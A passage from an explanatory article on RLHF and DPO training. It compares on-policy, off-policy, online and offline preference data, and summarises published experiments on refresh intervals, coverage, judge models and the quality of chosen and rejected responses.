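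Fresh responses from the policy may not be strictly on-policy, because the sampling method can change their probabilities. Gao and colleagues count top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens, as a way of collecting on-policy data. With k = 2, the old model in the running example would write A 62.5% of the time, B 37.5% and C never. Lanchantin and colleagues avoided this by sampling from the unaltered probabilities during training.

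### The refresh interval

Lanchantin and colleagues replace the yes-or-no distinction with a number, s. They use one copy of the model to generate responses and train another, copying the trained parameters into the generating model after every s updates. The latest policy generates every response when s = 1, and the starting model generates them all when s = ∞.

They tried values of 1, 5, 10, 100 and infinity, though not all of them on every task. The table works out what these mean for a run of 1,500 updates, the length of their training on everyday requests:

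| s | Versions of the model that write responses | Average age of a response, in updates | Updates with strictly on-policy responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 300 | 2 | 20% |
| 10 | 150 | 4.5 | 10% |
| 100 | 15 | 49.5 | 1% |
| ∞ | 1 | 749.5 | 0.07% |

They call the values in between "semi-online", but s measures how out of date the model generating the responses is, not when the feedback arrives. Even at s = 100, a reward model can score each response as soon as it is finished.

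The scale also doesn't cover responses written by people or other models. And it counts updates regardless of their size, although ten large updates can change a policy more than a hundred small ones. The KL divergence between the generating model and the current policy would measure the mismatch more directly, but s is easier to set in advance.

### Why DPO can be online and PPO can use stale data

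DPO can train on new pairs as well as stored ones because its loss does not depend on where the responses came from or when they were compared. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) nevertheless calls DPO and similar losses "off-policy" even when the current policy has just generated the responses. The term describes where the losses came from, but it is confusing as a label for the data.

PPO, by contrast, needs responses from a policy close to the current one, though its probability ratios correct for small differences.

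In the running example, suppose the old model's responses have an average reward of 0.7, and training has since reached the best policy at β = 1. Weighting the rewards of A, B and C by their probability ratios of 0.36, 0.97 and 2.65 gives an average of 1.35, the new policy's true average reward. But if a response had become 485 million times as likely, a single copy of it would outweigh the rest of the batch. PPO therefore clips the ratios, and developers usually make only a few updates before collecting new responses.

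The theoretical support for training on stale responses is less certain for GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the proof behind PPO's weighting relies on a separate advantage for each token, whereas GRPO gives the whole response one score. They therefore ran GRPO only at s = 1.

### Whether a fixed reward model is a live source of feedback

In ordinary RLHF, a reward model scores responses as the policy generates them, but the reward model was trained on human preferences collected before the policy's training began. Gao and colleagues call the method online because they treat the scores as live feedback. Guo and Xiong call PPO with a fixed reward model "on-policy but offline" because it collects no new human preferences during training. The 2023 survey *Interactive Natural Language Processing* also lists InstructGPT's use of PPO under offline reinforcement learning.

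Guo and Xiong point out that if a developer trains a reward model on 10,000 comparisons and uses it to score a million responses, the scores contain no new human judgements. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) make a similar observation in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. In their experiments, the online method learned its judge from the same stored pairs that the offline method trained on directly, so it wasn't obvious beforehand that the online method would do better.

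But Guo and Xiong's own definition of online learning allows feedback from an approximation of people's preferences, and a fixed reward model is such an approximation. They also classify DPO with a live judge as fully online, although the judge may be just as fixed.

The problem with a fixed reward model is that it may be wrong about new responses, and no person has checked the scores it gives them. Being fixed is not itself the problem, since the scoring rules of a video game never change during training and are still right about every new move. A program that checks maths answers reliably also largely avoids the problem.

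Gao and colleagues' usage is easier to apply because it depends only on when the verdict arrives. Anyone using it should also state when people last judged the policy's responses. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) includes this in its definition of online RLHF, which involves collecting new preferences on the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model in every round.

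Guo and Xiong suggest that frequent human labels may also reduce the need for a KL penalty. They report a penalty weight of about 0.001 for Anthropic's early models, which were trained with frequent new labels, and 0.02 for InstructGPT, whose labels were mostly for the starting model's responses. The two projects differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish that the labels explain the difference.

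### The same words in different papers

Gao and colleagues separate the two questions, but not entirely consistently. They write in the main text that DPO can be online, but at the end of an appendix they call it offline, presumably meaning its usual form.

Kim and colleagues use "online on-policy" as a single description, and they call ordinary DPO data "purely offline and off-policy". In a footnote, they concede that training in rounds is "only partially online", because the data arrives in batches, and say they will simply call it on-policy.

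Zhao and colleagues sort methods by the source of the responses, and count replayed responses from earlier policies as off-policy. They mention offline and online only as background, but they do distinguish "offline" from "online" preference optimization. The online kind uses data from the current policy or one close to it.

DPO in rounds would therefore be online but mostly off-policy under Gao and colleagues' strict rule, on-policy and partially online under Kim and colleagues' definitions, and somewhere in between under Zhao and colleagues'. Tang and colleagues define "online" by which model generates the responses, which is what Gao and colleagues mean by "on-policy". Comparing results across these papers requires checking each training procedure, because the papers use the same labels differently.

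The terms can also describe tests. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) calls a test off-policy if it uses a fixed set of responses instead of the model's own. If C in the running example were harmful, a test on the old model's responses would find harm in 20% of them, but the best policy at β = 1 would produce C 53% of the time.

### What each arrangement costs

| Arrangement | Generation | Labelling | Waiting during training |
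|---|---|---|---|
| Stored responses by people or other models | None | Once, and many models can use the labels | None |
| Stored responses by the starting model | Once | Once for each starting model | None |
| Training in rounds | One batch per round | One batch per round | Between rounds |
| Live judge, s above 1 | Throughout, but partly in parallel with training | The judge scores every response | Little |
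| Live judge, s = 1 | Before every update | The judge scores every response | Before every update |

Waiting leaves hardware idle. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 processors for training and 8 for generation, or 16 for generation when they combined two tasks. Suppose writing and scoring a batch takes 60 seconds and an update takes 30. If these steps alternate, 1,500 updates take 37.5 hours. If the generating model writes the next batch during the current update, they take 25 hours, but each response is one update old. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* proposes this kind of overlap. A larger s allows more of it, because the generating model can write all the responses for the next s updates at once.

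Live human feedback is much harder to arrange. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) says that getting it for every response is usually infeasible because of the cost. The cost may be manageable for a small run. Lanchantin and colleagues' training on everyday requests used about 32 prompts per update, so collecting one comparison per prompt over 1,500 updates would require 48,000 comparisons. At two minutes each and Community Alignment's pay rates, these would cost roughly $45,000 to $144,000. But 32 raters would have to be on call throughout, and training would pause for a total of 50 hours while they worked.

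The developer would also have to pay for new labels on every run, whereas a stored dataset can be reused at no extra cost. With different settings, the policy generates different responses, so the old labels are no longer on-policy.

Developers therefore tend to get feedback from people occasionally and from a model constantly. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses this approach to train a model to write plans for research experiments. It treats direct training on an expert's scores as impractical, so a cheaper model provides the rewards and the expert gives that model written feedback. The expert in the experiment was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the experiment did not measure the cost of a human expert's time.

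## Whether training on a model's own responses works better

Having the current policy write new responses throughout training takes more compute than reusing stored ones, so developers need to know whether it produces a better model. Many researchers believe that, given equally good feedback, a model that trains on its own latest responses ends up better than a copy that trains on a fixed set.

According to Kim and colleagues, *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* is one of several papers from 2024 that found a large advantage for training on a model's own responses over offline training on human feedback. Comparisons like these can change both the responses and the source of the labels, so they don't show which change helped. Tang and colleagues report that Tajwar and others found no clear benefit from live sampling when the responses with the highest reward already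 lay within the range of the stored data.

### The size of the advantage

Lanchantin and colleagues kept more variables fixed. Every DPO run started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained on responses that some version of the policy had written. Within each task, all runs used the same source of feedback. The runs differed mainly in s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generated the responses. In the table, Math500 is a set of maths problems. The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4 for AlpacaEval 2.0 and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard.

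| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved every score, but the runs with fresher responses improved them much more. In maths, refreshing the generating model every 100 updates (s = 100) worked as well as refreshing it after every update (s = 1). The standard errors in maths are 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the small differences among the fresher runs mean little. For everyday requests, s = 100 made training too unstable, and s = 10 did clearly worse than s = 1 on Arena-Hard.

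The 30-point advantage of online over offline DPO on AlpacaEval probably exaggerates the improvement people would notice. A language model chose the winners, and the advantage on Arena-Hard was only 12 points. The model with the highest AlpacaEval score also fell from 47.4% to 35.0% on the maths test Math500, because it had trained only on everyday requests. Some runs also reset the reference policy whenever they refreshed the generating model, which may account for part of the advantage.

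Kim and colleagues found a smaller advantage for on-policy training with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which began with an AlpacaEval score of 32.0%. Three passes of off-policy DPO raised the score to 41.3%, while three rounds of on-policy DPO raised it to 45.4%. The two models were within two points of each other on six tests of knowledge, maths and reasoning, and the off-policy model did better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

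### Testing the explanations

Tang and colleagues tried to find out what causes the advantage. They took four datasets of stored comparisons, had an 11-billion-parameter model relabel every pair, and treated its labels as people's true preferences. For the offline run, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these pairs. For the online run, they first trained a judge of the same size on the pairs, then used it to compare responses that the policy wrote during training. Both runs used the IPO loss.

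The researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, since a policy that has moved further has had more opportunity to improve and to over-optimise. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. Two differences between the runs should have favoured the offline policies. The offline run used the true labels, while the online run's labels came from an imperfect judge. The researchers also tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training.

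Tang and colleagues tested whether online training works better simply because the policy sees a wider range of responses. They saved all the pairs from an online run, about 128,000, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, as expected. When the pairs were in random order, the policy did little better than one trained on the ordinary offline dataset, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online result.

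The shuffled run had the same responses and labels as the online run, so on most of the datasets the range of responses can't be the whole explanation. The order matters too, because a model learns little from a pair of polished summaries while it still gets the facts wrong, or from a pair of clumsy ones once it no longer writes that way. A little shuffling did no harm, which fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that responses up to 100 updates old still work well in maths.

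Tang and colleagues also tested whether the stored responses were too poor to learn from. They had the final online policy, which was much better, write both responses to each prompt, and had the 11-billion-parameter model label them. A policy trained offline on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model and did worse than one trained on the stored responses.

Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, which makes the data close to on-policy for the first few updates. The original stored pairs already had this advantage, because the SFT model had learned to imitate both responses in every pair. The offline policy therefore started with data that was close to on-policy, but the data became less so as the policy changed.

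Tang and colleagues conclude that neither coverage nor quality convincingly explains the gap, but two of their results make coverage look more important. First, training on the shuffled online data matched online training when they used a simpler loss, which trains the policy to imitate the better response in each pair and ignore the other. Second, as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between the shuffled run and the online run narrowed on two of the three tasks tested. Order may therefore matter less for today's much larger models. However, ordinary offline training caught up more slowly, and a developer can't get the shuffled data without doing an online run first.

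### How coverage improves during training

Kim and colleagues explain the advantage of on-policy training by tracking how coverage changes from round to round. Coverage describes how well the sampled responses represent those that the target policy π* would write. A simple measure is the largest value of

π*(y) / π(y)

over all responses, where π is the policy that writes the training data. Despite the name, a lower value means better coverage. In the running example at β = 1, C has the largest ratio, 2.65. Kim and colleagues use a more refined measure, based on how much the responses' features vary under each policy, which is never larger than this ratio.

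If all the data comes from the old model, coverage never improves. But if one round of training changes the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the largest ratio falls to about 1.3. The next batch contains more of the responses that matter, so the same number of comparisons gives a more accurate result. With large enough batches, each round reduces the error by at least a constant factor.

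Let ε be the acceptable distance between the parameters of the learned policy and those of the target, R a limit on how far the target can be from the starting policy, and C the worst coverage within that distance. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the number of comparisons needed is

offline: C / ε²

on-policy: the larger of R² / ε² and C × log(R/ε)

For example, if C is 10,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, offline training needs about a million comparisons and on-policy training about 39,000. The on-policy formula still has a 1/ε² term, but that term no longer multiplies the coverage. As ε gets very small, the advantage therefore levels off at a factor of C/R², which is 400 here. If C is only 10, the formulas give on-policy training no advantage, which fits Tajwar and others' finding about stored data that already includes the best responses.

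The result depends on several assumptions:

- Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and every round gets new labels that reflect people's true preferences.
- The logarithm of π/π_ref is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a constant for each prompt, and the target policy also has this form.
- These features vary enough under the target policy for comparisons to reveal all the weights.
- Coverage changes fairly smoothly with distance from the target, and rewards have a limit.
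- Each batch is larger than a threshold that grows with C, and DPO finds the best fit to it.

A real language model changes its features as it learns, so the formulas can't predict how many comparisons a developer will need. Labels usually come from an imperfect judge, and Kim and colleagues note that the policy would then learn the judge's preferences. The offline figure describes the worst case, so training on a particular dataset may work much better.

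Their theory also suggests that good coverage matters more than where the responses come from. They propose taking half the data from the current policy and half from a distribution that the developer computes before training, chosen so that the data is informative about every possible response. This method needs only two rounds, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on C. However, computing the distribution requires considering all possible responses to every prompt, which isn't feasible for ordinary text.

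Kim and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory's general prediction but don't test the formulas. They trained two copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, one on-policy, with five rounds of new responses, and one off-policy, with five passes through the first round's data. The on-policy copy kept improving, while the off-policy copy stalled and even got worse after its first pass. But the on-policy copy also received five times as many labels. The formulas compare how many labels each method needs, so a fair test would have given the off-policy copy just as many labelled pairs.

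### A judge trained on the same pairs

Kim and colleagues' theory assumes a supply of new, accurate labels. The judge in Tang and colleagues' online runs was trained only on the stored pairs, so the theory doesn't explain why training with that judge worked better.

When training on a model's own responses works better, it is probably because judging is easier to learn than writing. Suppose the stored comparisons show that raters dislike summaries with the wrong date. A judge only has to learn to check the date, while a policy has to learn to write the right one in every kind of sentence. The judge can then score thousands of new summaries, including ones with mistakes that never appeared in the stored pairs. This adds no information about people's preferences, but it lets the policy apply more of that information to its own writing.

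Tang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. A policy trained on pairs also acts as its own reward model, so they compared the offline policies with the separate judges. On the training pairs, the separate judges were correct about 70–90% of the time, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. The separate judges were also more accurate on responses the online policy generated, although their accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the stored data.

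This comparison somewhat favors the judge, which received both responses together, whereas a policy assigns a probability to each one separately. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model scoring one response at a time would have been a better comparison.

Making a policy better at ranking stored pairs of responses doesn't reliably improve the responses it writes. The offline policies ranked 60–70% of the stored pairs correctly and the online policies slightly less than half, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little relationship to win rate.

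Both kinds of training made the chosen responses in the stored pairs less likely, but offline training did so more. The lost probability can go to responses that don't appear in any comparison, as the earlier example from Xu and others showed. Only a live judge can give those responses low scores.

If this explanation is right, online training should help less where writing a response is no harder than judging one, as with yes-or-no questions. It should also stop helping once the policy over-optimises against the judge, as eventually happened in Tang and colleagues' online runs.

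### When other models' responses work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that whether training on a model's own responses works better depends on the model. They trained three models with DPO for two rounds, using either stored responses from UltraFeedback or new ones that the model wrote at the start of the round. PairRM, a small pairwise model, labelled all the pairs, so both kinds of data reflected the same preferences. The table shows the change in AlpacaEval score, in percentage points, from one round of training. The last column shows how often PairRM preferred the model's own responses to the stored ones before that round.

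| Model at the start of the round | Gain from stored responses | Gain from own responses | Own responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 | 62% |
| The same, after a round on stored responses | +0.1 | +12.8 | 66% |
| The same, after a round on its own | +2.3 | +10.5 | 69% |
| Zephyr 7B, SFT only | +12.7 | +5.6 | 40% |
| The same, after a round on stored responses | +3.0 | +12.5 | 66% |
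| The same, after a round on its own | +8.5 | +5.5 | 58% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | +0.2 | −1.6 | 23% |
| The same, after a round on stored responses | +0.5 | −1.1 | 25% |
| The same, after a round on its own | +1.5 | +1.3 | 23% |

In the first round, Llama gained three times as much from its own responses as from stored ones, while Zephyr gained only 0.4 times as much. But after a round on stored responses, Zephyr gained more from its own. It reached 33.3% when trained on stored responses first and its own second, compared with 23.8% after two rounds on stored responses and 19.2% after two rounds on its own.

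Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, the model doesn't yet write many good responses and benefits from a varied set written by other models. In the second, it writes well enough to learn from comparisons between its own responses. To find out which stage a model is in, they have the judge compare its responses with the stored ones. They then train the model on whichever kind wins more often.

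This rule picked the better data in eight of the nine cases. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. PairRM preferred Zephyr's new responses to the stored ones 58% of the time, but training on the stored ones improved Zephyr more. When Sun and colleagues corrected for length, Zephyr's responses won only 46% of the comparisons. The rule can therefore fail when the judge is biased toward long responses.

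They found a similar pattern with SLiC-HF in place of DPO, with one large exception. Llama scored 28.9% after a round on stored responses, but its score fell to 12.7% after a further round on its own responses, which the rule had recommended.

These results can be reconciled with Kim and colleagues' theory, in which on-policy DPO improves quickly only if the first batch is large enough to contain useful information about the target policy. A weak model rarely writes a good response, so its coverage is poor and the batch would have to be enormous. While the model is weak, the judge mostly chooses between two bad responses. Training on responses from other sources can get the model past this stage, as it apparently did for Zephyr.

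Sun and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of quality from that of authorship by training Zephyr on pairs of responses that Llama had written. These were better than the stored responses but less varied. In the first round, Zephyr gained 5.4 points from them, about as much as from its own responses and less than half as much as from the stored ones. After a round of training on stored responses, it gained 8.6 points from Llama's responses and 12.5 from its own.

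In the second comparison, training a model on its own responses worked better than training it on Llama's good ones only when AlpacaEval corrected for length. Without that correction, the two resulting models had almost the same win rate, 36.9% with the model's own responses and 37.0% with Llama's.

Sun and colleagues attribute the first-round result to variety. Another possibility is that two responses from Llama are usually close in quality, while stored responses from different models often aren't. Zephyr may then have learned more from the stored pairs because one response was often clearly better than the other.

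### The chosen response and the difference within the pair

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the chosen response matters most, based partly on experiments that started from the SFT version of Tulu 3. A reward model sorted several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into five levels of quality. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best one, varying the quality of the rejected response changed the score by only about three points.

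Improving the chosen response also widens the difference between it and the rejected one, so either change could explain the first result. The paper therefore uses new datasets that separate the two changes more carefully. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the average difference stayed almost the same, while a larger difference added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

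Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two responses, even if both are worse than what it already writes. They illustrate this with the number of bold headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. SFT on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, but DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was chosen over one with two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. DPO with the preference reversed lowered the average to 1.1.

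The experiment shows that SFT moves a model towards the example response, while DPO can move it past the preferred response by exaggerating how that response differs from the rejected one. If the two responses differ in accuracy instead of the number of headings, the model can in principle become more accurate than any response in its training data.

Geng and colleagues then tried this on a realistic scale, starting from the same Tulu 3 SFT model as *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. A small model wrote every chosen response and an even smaller one wrote every rejected response, with no judge to check which was better. The original Tulu 3 preference data instead used models of up to 72 billion parameters to write responses and GPT-4o to grade them, at a cost of about $10,000 for the grading. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks:

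| Source of chosen and rejected responses | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after DPO (before: 57.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 preference data | – | 63.0 |

Data from a pair of cheap models worked as well as the expensive data, and even responses from a model that scored more than 11 points below the student helped the student improve. The student wrote none of the Qwen or Llama responses, so a model can benefit from DPO without training on its own responses. Geng and colleagues didn't run online DPO on the same prompts, so we don't know how much more it would have achieved.

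Their further tests may explain why the two papers emphasise different things. They built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o grade the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average difference in grade between paired responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Higher-quality chosen responses also helped, but mainly until they reached the level of the model being trained. Both papers could be right if, in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, the differences were already large enough and the poorer chosen responses were below the SFT model's own level. But the two papers measured quality on different scales, so their results can't be used to check this.

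The choice of benchmark probably matters too. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* relies mostly on AlpacaEval, where scores varied far more than on the paper's tests of knowledge or maths. Geng and colleagues' average gives AlpacaEval only one eleventh of the weight.

The theory in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* is also more even-handed than its conclusion. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

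π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [ π_w(y) / π_l(y) ]^(1/β)

where π_w(y) and π_l(y) are the frequencies of y among the chosen and the rejected responses. At β = 0.1, a response that is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected becomes 1,024 times as likely relative to one that is equally common in both. Only the ratio of the two frequencies matters, which supports Geng and colleagues' view at least as well. But a response that appears in neither group gets no direct push, so good responses still have to be somewhere in the data.

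The paper also tested how much a model's own responses help when the chosen responses are already good. In one experiment, the current policy wrote all the rejected responses while the chosen ones stayed fixed. This scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval, only slightly better than the 35.8% from SFT on the chosen responses. In another experiment, adding 10% on-policy data raised the score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

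Using a model's own responses as the chosen ones can also help if the rejected ones are worse. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. The gain was small, but it required no responses better than those the model could already write. SFT on the model's own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2.

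A clear difference in quality isn't always enough, however. Two of Geng and colleagues' 21 datasets made the Tulu model worse. In both, a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Training lowered the probability of both responses, and Geng and colleagues suspect that it taught the model to avoid good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own. Tang and colleagues had the same kind of failure when their best policy wrote both responses in each pair. They got better results by taking one response from the model they were about to train. A developer can collect those responses once, before training starts, and doesn't need to sample from the model during training.
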